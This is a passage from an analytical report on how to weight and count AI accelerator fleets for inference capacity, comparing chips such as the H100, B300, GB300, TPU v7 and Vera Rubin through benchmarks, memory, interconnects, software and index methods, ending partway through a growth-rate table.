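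An analyst therefore has to choose a minimum speed before reading a weight off the curve. Nexithon Technologies recommends counting only the requests that a system completes within set time limits, a measure called goodput. The choice of minimum speed can also change which chip looks better. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) reports that AMD's MI355X serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss at lower cost than Nvidia's B200 below 225 tokens per second per user, but at higher cost above that speed.

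### The model and the memory it needs

The H200 counts as one H100e, although it has more memory than the H100 and 1.4 times the memory bandwidth. Wing VC puts its token output at up to 1.9 times the H100's on Meta's Llama 70B. The gain is larger than the increase in bandwidth, probably because the extra memory also lets the chip serve more requests at once.

Memory matters even more for a model that barely fits. Llama 405B needs about 1,053 gigabytes of memory at 16-bit precision, while eight H100s have 640 and eight of AMD's MI300Xs have 1,536. In a late-2024 test by the software company dstack, the MI300Xs produced about 1,970 tokens per second and the H100s produced 643. Even at 8-bit precision, the parameters would take up about 405 gigabytes, leaving at most 235 gigabytes for users' requests on the H100s and more than 1,100 on the MI300Xs.

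The threefold gap applies to that model. A much smaller model would leave plenty of spare memory on both servers, so the MI300X would probably have a smaller lead.

### Long contexts and recorded coding sessions

Coding agents send much longer requests than the original InferenceX tests. Wing VC cites a study of 4,265 agent sessions in which the median request had 126,000 tokens of earlier context and produced about 252 tokens of output. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) say in *AgentX* that tests with fixed request lengths measure such work inaccurately. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis added the AgentX benchmark, which replays real coding sessions.

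According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets*, volunteers let the firm record their sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The firm removes the prompts and code but keeps a record of each request's length and timing, which parts repeat earlier text, and when an agent starts subagents to work in parallel. It then fills the gaps with artificial text of the same length.

The first version uses 393 sessions, each with at least 20 requests. The median request has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. Each replay starts partway through a session, after a warm-up that fills the chips' memory with the context they would have stored by then. The benchmark then measures output for an hour and repeats the test with different numbers of agents.

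Unlike fixed requests, recorded sessions include context that grows from one step to the next, pauses while agents run tools, and bursts of requests from subagents. Most importantly, much of each request in these sessions repeats earlier context, and Quilici and colleagues report that the chips can reuse stored results for more than 95% of the input.

This reuse makes "tokens per second" ambiguous. Suppose a request has the median input and output lengths, and the chips reuse 95% of the input.

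| What the analyst counts | Tokens in the request |
|---|---|
| Output only | 444 |
| Output and newly processed input | about 7,500 |
| Output and all input | about 142,000 |

A chip that completes one such request per second could have any of these three numbers as its weight. For the same work, a company that counts all input would report about 19 times as many tokens as one that leaves out reused input. Reused tokens still take up memory and bandwidth. But according to Wing VC, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google charge about 90% less for them, which suggests that they are much cheaper to process.

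Reuse also depends on equipment outside the chip. The storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius replayed coding sessions on a server with eight B300s. Nexithon Technologies reports that the server produced 3.7 times as many output tokens per chip-hour when it could keep old context in shared flash storage as when it used only the chips' own memory. Without the shared storage, 60% of the prefill work repeated earlier calculations. WEKA sells such storage, so the measurement is not independent, but the mechanism is plausible.

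AgentX is an imperfect guide to the whole fleet because its sessions all come from volunteers using one coding tool, while chips in the fleet also serve chatbots, search engines and many other products. Faster systems also get further through the sessions in an hour, so two systems may handle slightly different mixes of requests.

### The links between chips

According to Wing VC, SemiAnalysis measured 941 tokens per second from each B200 chip in a standard eight-chip server running the model DeepSeek R1, and 4,130 from each chip in a GB200 rack. At those rates, 72 chips would produce about 297,000 tokens per second in one rack and about 68,000 in nine servers.

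The rack version's rated speed is only about 10% higher, so most of the 4.4-fold difference comes from the links between chips. DeepSeek R1 contains hundreds of experts, and when they are on different chips, the chips must exchange data for every token. A chip in the rack can send data to any of the other 71 at 900 gigabytes per second. Between eight-chip servers on an ordinary network, the speed is about 50 gigabytes per second.

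The rack's 4.4-fold advantage applies when each user gets a fast response, and it shrinks to 1.7-fold at lower speeds per user. An analyst who assumes every Blackwell chip matches the rack's per-chip output would therefore overstate the output of chips in ordinary servers by a factor of 1.7 to 4.4, at least for this model.

The links between chips can also change which type looks best. Golden and colleagues calculated that running Llama 70B takes from 2 to 576 accelerators, depending on the platform. Groq's chips have very fast memory but little of it, so a model has to be spread over many of them. Groq was among the best platforms for decode when the researchers ignored communication between chips, but not when they included it.

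### Software on the same chip

Software can greatly change a chip's measured output. Wing VC reports that the MI355X served Qwen3.5, a model from Alibaba, at 192 tokens per second in February 2026 and 3,660 in May. The difference came from three changes to SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models. Two merged several steps into one, which usually reduces reads and writes to memory, and the third rewrote a step that keeps the model's internal numbers in a suitable range.

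Wing VC, an investment firm, credits SemiAnalysis for the rack comparison but gives no source, request length or speed per user for these figures. They show that software can greatly change a chip's measured output, but they are a poor basis for a fleet weight. A nineteenfold gain from three changes also suggests that the February software used very little of what the chip could do.

Other chips gained less from software updates. The B200 became about five times as fast on gpt-oss in two months, while the H200 did not improve in four months with TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's own serving software. Better software therefore can't be treated as a single multiplier for the whole fleet, because it raises the weights of only some chips.

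A benchmark can also influence the software it measures. Quilici and colleagues count more than 70 changes that developers made to public serving programs using AgentX as a guide, and they say most of the improvements carry over to real services. The tests mainly use publicly available software and recommended settings, so that the results are close to what an ordinary customer would get.

### Recent results for TPU v7 and Vera Rubin

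InferenceX originally covered only Nvidia and AMD chips. In September 2026, SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) presented the first independent results for Google's TPU v7. Running Qwen3.5 in 8-bit arithmetic, the chip delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than the B200 and B300. Qwen3.5 was the first model Google optimised for its new public software, so the result may be better than a typical model would have achieved at that time.

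AgentX results for four models followed in November. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026), in *The Iron(wood) Throne*, report the following comparisons of output per dollar:

| Model | TPU v7 format | TPU v7 compared with other chips |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 8-bit | 1.2 to 2.7 times the B200, B300 and MI355X in 8-bit; behind Nvidia chips in 4-bit |
| Qwen3.5 | 8-bit | Ahead of the GB300 in 8-bit; about level with it in 4-bit |
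| Kimi K3 | 4-bit parameters | About level with the GB300; 1.15 to 2.5 times the GB200, B200, B300 and MI355X |
| Muse Spark Open | 4-bit parameters | Competitive |

These figures can't serve directly as fleet weights, because they measure output per dollar rather than per chip. To convert them, an analyst needs the cost of running each chip:

**output per chip-hour = output per dollar × cost per chip-hour**

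For example, if a TPU v7 cost two thirds as much per hour as a B300, 50% more output per dollar would mean the same output per chip.

The rankings may also change soon. After Google's first AgentX result for Qwen3.5, Nvidia assigned engineers to respond. In Nvidia's first new submission, the TPU v7 in 8-bit still produced 1.64 times as much per dollar as the GB300 in 4-bit across most of the curve. Shan and colleagues think Nvidia could regain a slight lead in that comparison.

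The most detailed figures for Vera Rubin come from Nvidia itself. NVIDIA (2026) compared it with the GB300, running Kimi K3 in MLPerf Endpoints, a new benchmark of coding and office tasks. Both systems had to give each user at least 50 tokens per second on average. The per-chip and per-kilowatt figures below are calculated from the published totals.

| | Vera Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 32 | 48 |
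| Simultaneous requests | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second, whole system | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Tokens per second per user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Tokens per second per chip | 1,294 | 46 |
| Power | 101 kW | 60 kW |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 37 |

Vera Rubin's output was about 28 times the GB300's per chip and 11 times per kilowatt. The gap per chip is so large because Vera Rubin handled 32 requests per chip, while the GB300 handled one. A lower minimum speed might have let the GB300 serve many more users and could have narrowed the gap considerably. When the two systems handled the same number of requests, Vera Rubin was only three to five times as fast for each user across three models.

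MLCommons had verified the GB300 result but not yet the Vera Rubin one when Nvidia published the comparison. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports a much bigger advantage from an earlier Nvidia measurement, which used the AgentX workload and the model DeepSeek V4 Pro. In those results, which SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed, Vera Rubin produced up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt. That figure is for the most favourable point on the curve, so it would overstate the gain at most other speeds.

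Nvidia also says the GB300 delivers up to 15 times the token output per megawatt of Hopper on the same model. Multiplying this by Nvidia's figure for Vera Rubin over the GB300 would make Vera Rubin 450 times as productive as Hopper, but the two maximums may occur at different speeds per user. A fleet estimate requires comparing all three generations under the same conditions.

### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

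Epoch AI published an index in November 2026 that gives each chip one score for inference. It built the index because inference performance can improve much more than a chip's rated arithmetic speed. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by memory and communication between chips as well as by FLOP/s.

Nexithon Technologies reports that the index models agentic workloads and expresses each chip's capacity in GB300-equivalents. A GB300 in an NVL72 rack scores about 25 times as high as an H100, although its rated 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times the H100's. It also scores about 1.9 times as high as a B300 in an eight-chip server. The relative scores below follow from those ratios.

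| Chip | Inference index | Rated 8-bit speed |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 in a 72-chip rack | 1 | 1 |
| B300 in an eight-chip server | 0.53 | about 0.9 |
| H100 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

The rack accounts for only part of the GB300's lead. Even in an eight-chip server, a B300 scores about 13 times as high as an H100. Some of that difference comes from faster arithmetic, but the B300 also has more than three times as much memory, which matters a great deal when every request has a long context.

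Test results broadly support these scores. The index's factor of 1.9 for the rack is within the range of 1.7 to 4.4 measured for the previous version of Blackwell. Nvidia claims 15 times Hopper's output per megawatt. If a GB300 needed as much IT power as a GB200, which is about 44% more than an H100 needs, the gain per chip would be up to about 22 times, close to the index's 25.

But Nvidia's figure comes from its own best case and from a model that is especially hard to serve on Hopper chips. Even if every parameter used only 4 bits, DeepSeek V4 Pro would take up 800 gigabytes, which is more than the memory of eight H100s. The GB300's lead would probably be much smaller on a small model with short prompts. The index is better suited to estimating capacity for agents than for inference in general.

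An analyst can calculate a modelled score for any chip whose specifications are available, even if nobody has tested it publicly. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* can therefore weight a whole fleet by combining the index with chip sales. But the model may miss software problems like the MI355X's, which only a test would show.

### Fixed or current software

An analyst who tracks the fleet over several years also needs to decide whether to use the same software for every year or the software that was current each year. This choice can change the growth rate even if the chips, model and requests stay the same.

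Suppose a fleet has 100 old chips in the first year and gains 100 new ones in the second. With first-year software, an old chip produces 100 tokens per second and a new one 150. Better software in the second year raises these figures to 125 and 300.

| Software used | First year | Second year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year software for both years | 10,000 | 25,000 | 2.5-fold |
| Second-year software for both years | 12,500 | 42,500 | 3.4-fold |
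| Each year's own software | 10,000 | 42,500 | 4.25-fold |

The first two rows each hold software fixed, so they isolate the effect of buying hardware. Their growth rates differ because the new software helps the new chips more than the old ones. When the effects of hardware and software depend on each other, there is no single correct way to divide the growth between them.

The third row shows how much the fleet could produce in each year. Part of its growth comes from chips that were already installed, whose output rises by a quarter. The MI355X is an extreme real example. If all of the roughly 53,000 MI350X and MI355X chips in Epoch AI's sales table had matched the MI355X's two results on Qwen3.5, their combined output would have risen in three months from about 10 million to 194 million tokens per second.

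Old software is a poor choice for a fixed series because it may not run on chips released later, and it can permanently undervalue a chip whose software was immature when the series began. Chen and colleagues built a benchmark that runs every night because one-time results quickly go out of date. A better way to isolate the effect of hardware is to test every chip with recent software and apply the resulting weights to earlier years too. The analyst then has to recalculate the whole series whenever the weights change.

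Estimates of real capacity in a given year should be based on the software in use that year, which public tests can only approximate. Some owners take months to install updates, so their chips may produce fewer tokens than in the latest benchmark. Others, such as Google, have spent years tuning private software for their own models, and their chips may produce considerably more.

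## How newer chip generations drive fleet growth

Even with the same software, a fleet's capacity can grow because its owners buy more chips or because they buy better ones. The two effects multiply:

**growth in capacity = growth in the number of chips × growth in average capacity per chip**

The formula works for a quarter's sales and for the whole fleet, but the two can give very different answers.

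### More Nvidia chips or better ones

The January 2026 sales table from Epoch AI has enough detail to calculate both factors for Nvidia.

| Quarter | Chips sold | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 690,000 | 0.83 | 571,000 |
| Q2 2024 | 873,000 | 0.78 | 682,000 |
| Q3 2024 | 1,066,000 | 0.78 | 832,000 |
| Q4 2024 | 1,208,000 | 1.03 | 1,238,000 |
| Q1 2025 | 1,212,000 | 1.40 | 1,699,000 |
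| Q2 2025 | 1,032,000 | 1.84 | 1,897,000 |
| Q3 2025 | 1,032,000 | 2.30 | 2,373,000 |

Over these 18 months, the number of chips Nvidia sold per quarter grew 1.50-fold and their average capacity grew 2.78-fold, so the capacity sold grew 4.15-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 28% of that growth came from more chips and 72% from higher capacity per chip. The capacity sold grew 2.6-fold a year, close to the 2.5-fold that Josh You estimates for all makers since 2024 in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

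Until the third quarter of 2024, all the growth in capacity came from selling more chips, and the average chip became slightly weaker because more of them were H20s. Over the following year, the number of chips sold fell by 3% while the average capacity per chip almost tripled. Between the first and third quarters of 2025, the number of chips Nvidia sold fell by 15% but their total capacity rose by 40%, so a chip count alone would have missed this growth.

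During the 2023 boom, growth in the computing capacity Nvidia sold came mainly from selling more chips. Between the first quarters of 2023 and 2024, its quarterly capacity sold grew 6.2-fold. The number of chips grew 4.5-fold, while the average capacity per chip grew only 1.4-fold, even though the H100 was replacing the A100.

Epoch AI found that performance per dollar across 24 chip types from several makers also improved unevenly. It rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as spending shifted to Blackwell chips.

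Some of the 2.78-fold gain in the average capacity of Nvidia's chips came from selling proportionally fewer of the weaker H20s, which fell from 20% of the chips it sold in early 2024 to less than 2% in the third quarter of 2025. Excluding H20s, the number of chips sold grew 1.84-fold and their average capacity grew 2.34-fold. Better chips then account for 58% of the growth in total capacity, compared with 72% when H20s are included.

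The split also depends on what counts as one chip. A Blackwell package contains two dies, costs more than an H100 and draws more power. The same 4.15-fold growth can therefore be split in several ways, using the unit counts, power ratings and inflation-adjusted spending in Epoch AI's data.

| What the analyst counts | Growth in quantity | Growth in capacity per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Packages | 1.50 | 2.78 |
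| Dies | 2.78 | 1.49 |
| Dollars | 2.23 | 1.86 |
| Watts of rated chip power | 2.88 | 1.44 |

Counting dies instead of packages swaps the two factors almost exactly, so that more silicon, rather than better chips, accounts for most of the growth. The total stays the same as long as the analyst gives each Blackwell die half the weight of a Blackwell package. The last row is the useful one for questions about electricity, because it shows that most of the extra capacity came from chips that together needed almost three times as much power.

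### Broadcom's TPU shipments

By You's estimate, the number of Google TPUs shipped by Broadcom rose by about 65% from the second to the third quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000, while their total capacity doubled to 2 million H100e. Average capacity per chip therefore rose by about 21%, so more of the growth came from additional chips than from greater capacity per chip.

Additional chips account for about 72% of the growth in capacity. The shift to more powerful chips explains why capacity grew faster than the number of chips, though the summary of the estimate attributes the doubling to that shift.

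The average H100e per chip is a clue to which TPUs Broadcom shipped. In the second quarter, about 485,000 chips provided 1 million H100e, or 2.06 each, which matches a mix of four TPU v7s to every v6e. TPU v7s alone would average 2.33, but the third-quarter figures imply 2.5. Rounding could explain the difference, or some of the chips may have been newer than the v7. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom began production shipments of Google's TPU 8i in its fiscal quarter to early August. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the 8i's performance matches or beats that of Nvidia's Vera Rubin, though he has an interest in promoting the chip.

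One quarter is too short to establish a trend. Doubling every quarter would mean 16-fold growth in a year, and much of the 21% gain per chip came from a change of chip models that Google can complete only once.

### The mix of sales and the mix of the fleet

A new chip generation can make up most sales long before it makes up most of the fleet. The table below compares Nvidia's sales in the third quarter of 2025 with everything it had sold since the start of 2022, without subtracting retired chips.

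| Chips | Share of units sold in the quarter | Share of all units sold since 2022 | Share of all H100e sold since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | 86% | 25% | 54% |
| H100, H200 and H800 | 12% | 48% | 41% |
| H20 | 2% | 16% | 2% |
| A100 and A800 | 0% | 11% | 3% |

During that quarter, older chips lost their majority of Nvidia's total capacity, but they still made up three-fourths of the chips. At the same pace of sales, Blackwells would have taken about four and a half more quarters, until late 2026, to become a majority of units, even if Nvidia had sold nothing else. Nvidia's sales have risen since, so Blackwells probably reached a majority some months earlier.

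Upgrades within a generation also take time to change the fleet. Epoch AI reported that the B300 made up most of the computing capacity Nvidia was selling. Yet at the end of September 2025, B300s were only 8% of the Nvidia chips sold since 2022 and accounted for 18% of those chips' total capacity.

The running fleet is older still, because most chips awaiting installation are new. If every chip took three months to start running, the fleet in operation at the end of September 2025 would have consisted of the chips sold by the end of June. Blackwells made up 17% of those chips and 42% of their capacity.

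Applying the latest quarter's average performance per chip to all chips sold can cause a large error. Nvidia had sold about 9.2 million chips by then. Multiplying by that quarter's average of 2.30 H100e per chip gives 21 million H100e. The correct total is 10.7 million, because chips sold since 2022 averaged only 1.16 H100e.

Rising chip numbers explain more of the growth in Nvidia's cumulative capacity sold than of the growth in its quarterly sales. From the end of March 2024 to the end of September 2025, the total capacity Nvidia had sold since 2022 grew 5.5-fold. The total number of chips grew 3.34-fold and average capacity per chip grew 1.65-fold, so the increase in chip numbers accounts for 71% of the growth. For quarterly sales over almost the same period, it accounts for 28%.

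If Nvidia had sold the same number of chips but they had not improved after early 2024, the total at 0.83 H100e per chip would have reached 7.3 million H100e. That is about a third less than the actual total, which gives another measure of Blackwell's effect. The fleet would still have almost quadrupled.

Public lists of data centres can make the fleet look older than it is. In July 2026, Air Street Press counted 460,904 deployed Hopper chips and about 120,000 deployed Blackwells, and called Hopper "the installed base". Even in that sample, Blackwells made up 19% of the chips and about 39% of the computing power, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e).

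The sample also seems to miss a larger share of the new chips. Its Hopper count equals about 10% of the H100s, H200s and H800s in Epoch AI's table, while its Blackwell count equals 5% of the Blackwells Nvidia had sold by September 2025, nine months before the tracker's date. Some of those Blackwells may have been waiting for power or buildings, but most had probably gone to data centres whose owners had not published the details.

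### The same sales under different weights

The figures so far weight each chip by its 8-bit speed. The table below applies other weights to Nvidia's sales in the first quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. The number of chips grows 1.50-fold in every row, so the rows differ only in how much the average capacity per chip changes.

| Weight | Growth in capacity per chip | Growth in capacity sold |
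|---|---|---|
| Every chip counts as one | 1 | 1.50 |
| 8-bit speed | 2.78 | 4.15 |
| TPP, the export-control score | 3.57 | 5.35 |
| Half of operations in 4 bits on Blackwell, the rest in 8 bits | 3.92 | 5.86 |
| All operations in 4 bits on Blackwell | 7.00 | 10.5 |

The choice between 8-bit and 4-bit weights affects the growth rate of sales more than it affects the size of the fleet, which 4-bit weights increase by about half. This is because nearly all the chips Nvidia sold in late 2025 supported 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, while none of those it sold in early 2024 did.

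Weighting chips by their performance in agentic inference also widens the gap between generations. Li estimates that the world's capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit arithmetic. Both figures use the same chip sales, so dividing the first by the second cancels out the number of chips and gives 1.77-fold growth in agentic capacity per unit of 8-bit speed.

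A fleet of only H100s and GB300s shows how agentic capacity can grow faster than 8-bit capacity. In Li's index, a GB300 in a rack scores about 25 times as high as an H100 but has only about 2.5 times its 8-bit speed, so one H100e of GB300 capacity does about as much agentic inference as ten H100s. If this fleet's 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold while the GB300 share of it rose from 30% to 62%, its agentic capacity would grow 4.6-fold. The real fleet includes many other chips, but the shift toward newer generations has the same effect.

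In this example, the gap would last only until GB300s made up the whole fleet, because buying more of them would then raise both measures at the same rate. Agentic capacity can keep growing faster only if the fleet keeps shifting toward systems that are better at agentic work relative to their 8-bit speed. A forecaster who extended the 4.6-fold rate for five years would be assuming a series of such shifts.

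According to Epoch AI, H100e conversions are most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit. The 4.6-fold figure is better for estimating how many agents the world can run.

### What newer systems add besides speed

Much of the advantage of newer chips comes from memory. SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations strain the chips' memory, because the system has to store earlier context or move it to slower storage. Since the model takes up a fixed amount of memory before any user arrives, a generation's improvement in memory can have a much larger effect than the total number of gigabytes suggests.

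Suppose a model's parameters take up 500 gigabytes, about the size of Kimi K2.6 at 4 bits per parameter. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 140 for users' context. A server with eight B300s has 2,304 gigabytes, which leaves 1,804. The newer server has 3.6 times the memory but 13 times the room for context. With a model half the size, it would have about five times the room.

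Links between chips also affect performance. NVIDIA claims that a GB300 rack can run up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as H200s on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and attributes this to the links among the rack's 72 chips. 8-bit speed per watt of rated chip power improved only about 1.5-fold from the H200 to the GB200. The 20-fold figure is NVIDIA's best case, on a model that is hard to fit on older servers, so it would be a poor weight for comparing chips that run ordinary chatbots.

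The contribution of 4-bit arithmetic is easier to isolate, because one chip can run the same model in two formats. In tests of Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 summarised in SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*, the H200 using 4-bit integers cost 2.71 to 2.95 times as much per token as the B200 using Nvidia's 4-bit floating-point format. The B200 cost 2.45 to 2.74 times as much per token with 4-bit integers as with the floating-point format. Dividing the first set of ratios by the second suggests that the B200 was only about 10% cheaper than the H200 when both used integers.

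In those tests, nearly all of the new chip's cost advantage depended on using the new format, though better-tuned software for that format may account for part of the difference. An owner who bought B200s and kept running the integer version would have gained little per dollar, even though each chip's rated 8-bit speed is about two and a half times the H200's.

### Is memory bandwidth growing faster than compute?

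Memory bandwidth is a simpler measure of inference capacity than a full index because it needs only one specification per chip. Epoch AI estimates that the chips shipped since 2022 have a combined bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second, and that this total is growing 4.1-fold a year. In its analysis of a possible compute shortage, Epoch AI compares this with 3.4-fold growth in arithmetic speed. It says inference capacity could grow by up to 4.1-fold a year while bandwidth is the bottleneck, but its model gives about 3.4-fold growth for both short and long prompts.

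Blackwell cannot explain the gap, because adding GB200s to the fleet slightly lowers its bandwidth per unit of 8-bit speed. A GB200 has 8 terabytes per second of bandwidth, or about 3.2 for each H100e. The fleet averages 3.5, which is 70 million terabytes per second divided by the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025.

The H200 did help, because it counts as one H100e but has 1.4 times the H100's bandwidth. Nvidia reports the two chips together, so Epoch AI estimated the split by fitting an S-shaped curve to six pieces of evidence. It estimated that H200s rose from about 5% of the combined shipments in the second quarter of 2024 to 85% in the first quarter of 2025. That change would have raised the average bandwidth of these chips by 31% without adding to their H100e total. But Blackwell was replacing both chips by then, so the effect on average bandwidth across all shipments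 was smaller and did not last.

Much of the gap may instead come from comparing a stock with a flow. The 4.1-fold rate appears to describe the running total since 2022, while Epoch AI fitted its earlier 3.3-fold rate for computing capacity to quarterly sales. A running total that starts near zero at first grows faster than sales.

Nvidia's 8-bit capacity shows how large this effect can be. From the second quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025, quarterly sales grew 2.9-fold a year, while the running total of those sales, counted from the start of 2022, grew 4.0-fold a year. That gap is larger than the one between 3.4 and 4.1, even though the quarterly sales and the running total weight chips the same way. Until the compute and bandwidth series both measure quarterly sales or both measure running totals, they are weak evidence that bandwidth is growing faster than compute.

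### Old weights and new weights

Two analysts who agree on the number of chips and on measuring tokens can still disagree about growth because the work has changed. The workload and number format determine how many old chips a new one counts as. Inflation similarly depends on the basket of goods, and a basket from ten years ago gives a different rate from today's.

Suppose a fleet keeps 90 old chips for three years while the number of new chips grows from 10 to 60 to 210. In the first year, users mostly have short chats, and a new chip does the work of two old ones. As users move to long agent sessions, a new chip does the work of four old chips in the second year and eight in the third.

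| Weights used for all three years | First year | Second year | Third year | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year's | 110 | 210 | 510 | 4.6-fold |
| Second year's | 130 | 330 | 930 | 7.2-fold |
| Third year's | 170 | 570 | 1,770 | 10.4-fold |

Each row correctly measures growth for one kind of work. The first row shows growth in the fleet's capacity for short chats, and the last shows growth in its capacity for long agent sessions. The new weights give faster growth here because the owner bought chips better suited to the new workload, as real buyers do when they choose hardware for agents.

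Taking the first year's total from the top row and the third year's from the bottom overstates growth at 16-fold, more than under any of the three workloads. The extra growth comes from revaluing the ten new chips that the owner already had in the first year.

The choice of unit does not cause this problem, because the chips' weights affect the growth rate only through their ratios to one another. Expressing every weight in GB300-equivalents instead of H100-equivalents divides the whole series by the same number, so the growth rate stays the same.

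A chained index avoids choosing one year's weights for the whole period. The analyst calculates growth for each pair of neighbouring years, using weights from those years, and multiplies the results:

- From the first year to the second, growth is 1.91-fold with the first year's weights and 2.54-fold with the second's. Their geometric mean is 2.20.
- From the second year to the third, growth is 2.82-fold with the second year's weights and 3.11-fold with the third's. Their geometric mean is 2.96.
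- Multiplying 2.20 by 2.96 gives 6.5-fold growth over the two years.

Economists call this a chained Fisher index. Its weights can change with the workload without the revaluation of old purchases counting as growth. However, 6.5 does not measure growth in any particular quantity, so an analyst cannot convert the index into tokens per second. The chained totals for separate countries or companies also may not add up to the world total. The index requires comparable tests of the old and new chips every year, and such tests exist for only some chips.

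The market for AI services shows how much a price index can depend on the method used to build it. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built price indices from 21,024 posted prices for AI models. An index that followed the price of each existing model fell by about 10% a year, while one that adjusted for the quality of the models on sale fell by about 52%. The cost of a completed task stopped falling because newer reasoning models used more tokens.

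In one of Zhu's checks, removing benchmarks that may have leaked into the models' training data left the ranking of models almost unchanged but changed the distances between them, moving the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6. Analysts can likewise agree that a GB300 beats a GB200 and that both beat an H100, but still get very different growth rates for the fleet if they disagree about how much better each chip is.

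### What Rubin could do to the measures

Measured by 8-bit performance, Nvidia's average chip can improve only a little between generations. The average was 2.30 H100e by the third quarter of 2025, and selling only Blackwells would have raised it just 10%, to 2.53. Further growth before Rubin therefore had to come almost entirely from selling more chips. This fits Epoch AI's suggestion that a possible slowdown in new capacity, not yet statistically significant, may reflect a lull between generations.

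The next shift starts with Rubin's first $20 billion of revenue, in the quarter to October 2026. How much Rubin raises each measure depends on where its improvements come from. Suppose a new chip is three times as good as the GB300 in some respect, and a fifth of the chips sold in a quarter are the new chip and the rest are GB300s.

| Source of the threefold gain | Rise in average 8-bit capacity | Rise in average 4-bit capacity | Rise in average agentic capacity |
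|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in every format, memory and links | 40% | 40% | about 40% |
| 4-bit arithmetic only | 0% | 40% | 0% to 40% |
| Memory and links only | 0% | 0% | up to 40% |

In the second case, an 8-bit series would show no progress per chip. Something similar has already happened on a small scale with the GB300. As B300s rose from a third to 61% of Nvidia's Blackwell sales between the second and third quarters of 2025, the average Blackwell's 4-bit capacity rose by 12% while its 8-bit capacity did not change. Only owners whose models could use the extra 4-bit capacity benefited.

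If the gain comes from closer links between chips, a chip's weight depends on the system it is installed in, so the analyst needs to know how many chips went into racks and how many into ordinary servers. Epoch AI's January table does not separate the two. The omission makes little difference to an 8-bit total, but with Li's index, moving a B300 from a rack to an eight-chip server would cut its weight by almost half.

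Early test results for Rubin vary too much with test conditions to determine its weight. In Nvidia's published results, its lead over the GB300 ranged from about threefold to 28-fold, depending largely on how many requests each system handled. If Rubins made up a fifth of a quarter's chips and GB300s the rest, a weight of 28 would raise the average capacity per chip 6.4-fold, compared with 1.4-fold for a weight of three.

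The best time to measure the ratio is while Nvidia is selling both Blackwell and Rubin. An analyst could then test them in the same quarter with the same models, minimum speed per user and up-to-date software, and use the result to link the Blackwell part of a series to the Rubin part. A year later, the software and workloads would have changed, and fewer testers might still be tuning the GB300.

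## How published fleet series compare and why they differ

Published estimates of the AI chip fleet range from 4 million to 20 million H100e, and estimates of its growth range from 2.3-fold to 3.3-fold a year. The estimates cover different makers and periods, and some describe the stock of chips while others describe sales. Disagreement between rival teams about the evidence explains little of the spread, because nearly all the estimates come from Epoch AI.

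| Series | Makers | Period | Unit | Stock or flow | Retired chips | Growth per year | Latest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, February 2025 | Nvidia | 2019 to 2024 | 16-bit FLOP/s | Stock | Removed, assuming an average life of five years | 2.3-fold | 4 million H100e |
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | 2022 to late 2025 | 8-bit H100e | Total is a stock, growth rate is for sales | Kept | 3.3-fold | More than 15 million H100e |
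| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Major makers | 2025 | 8-bit H100e | Both | Kept | 3-fold for the stock, 2.7-fold for additions | 20 million H100e sold, 12 million to 16 million running |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Major makers | Since 2024 | Computing power of chips sold | Flow | Not relevant | 2.5-fold | None |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | Major makers | One year | 8-bit speed and agentic inference | Apparently stock | Not stated | 2.6-fold and 4.6-fold | None |

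### From 4 million H100e to 20 million

The largest total exceeds the smallest because it uses a newer count of Nvidia's chips, includes other makers' chips, and covers another year of sales.

Epoch AI's January 2026 sales table puts Nvidia's sales from 2022 through 2024 at 4.7 million H100e, about 16% above the February 2025 figure for the same company and date. Rounding explains part of the gap, since anything up to 4.5 million rounds to 4 million. The February series also included chips that Nvidia sold before 2022 and removed chips likely to have worn out, while the January table does neither.

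Adding Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei raises the total at the end of 2024 to 6.7 million, using the later, lower count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Sales in 2025 then roughly triple that total.

The January table covers only part of the last quarter of 2025. Voronoi's graphic *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* covers the whole quarter, with 2.96 million H100e for Nvidia, 976,000 for Google, 226,000 for AMD, 221,000 for Amazon and 132,000 for Huawei. Adding these to the earlier quarters gives the following totals.

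| Maker | H100e sold by the end of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 13.6 million | 67% |
| Google | 3.8 million | 18% |
| AMD | 1.2 million | 6% |
| Amazon | 1.1 million | 6% |
| Huawei | 0.7 million | 3% |
| Total | 20.5 million | 100% |

Makers had sold about 16 million H100e by the end of September 2025, and the last quarter of that year added another 4.5 million. The sum agrees with the 20 million that Epoch AI reported in May 2026. The "more than 15 million" from January is an earlier point in the same series.

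### Reconciling the growth rates

The same data can reproduce most of the published growth rates.

| Year | H100e added | Growth in additions | H100e sold since 2022 | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 million | | 0.28 million | |
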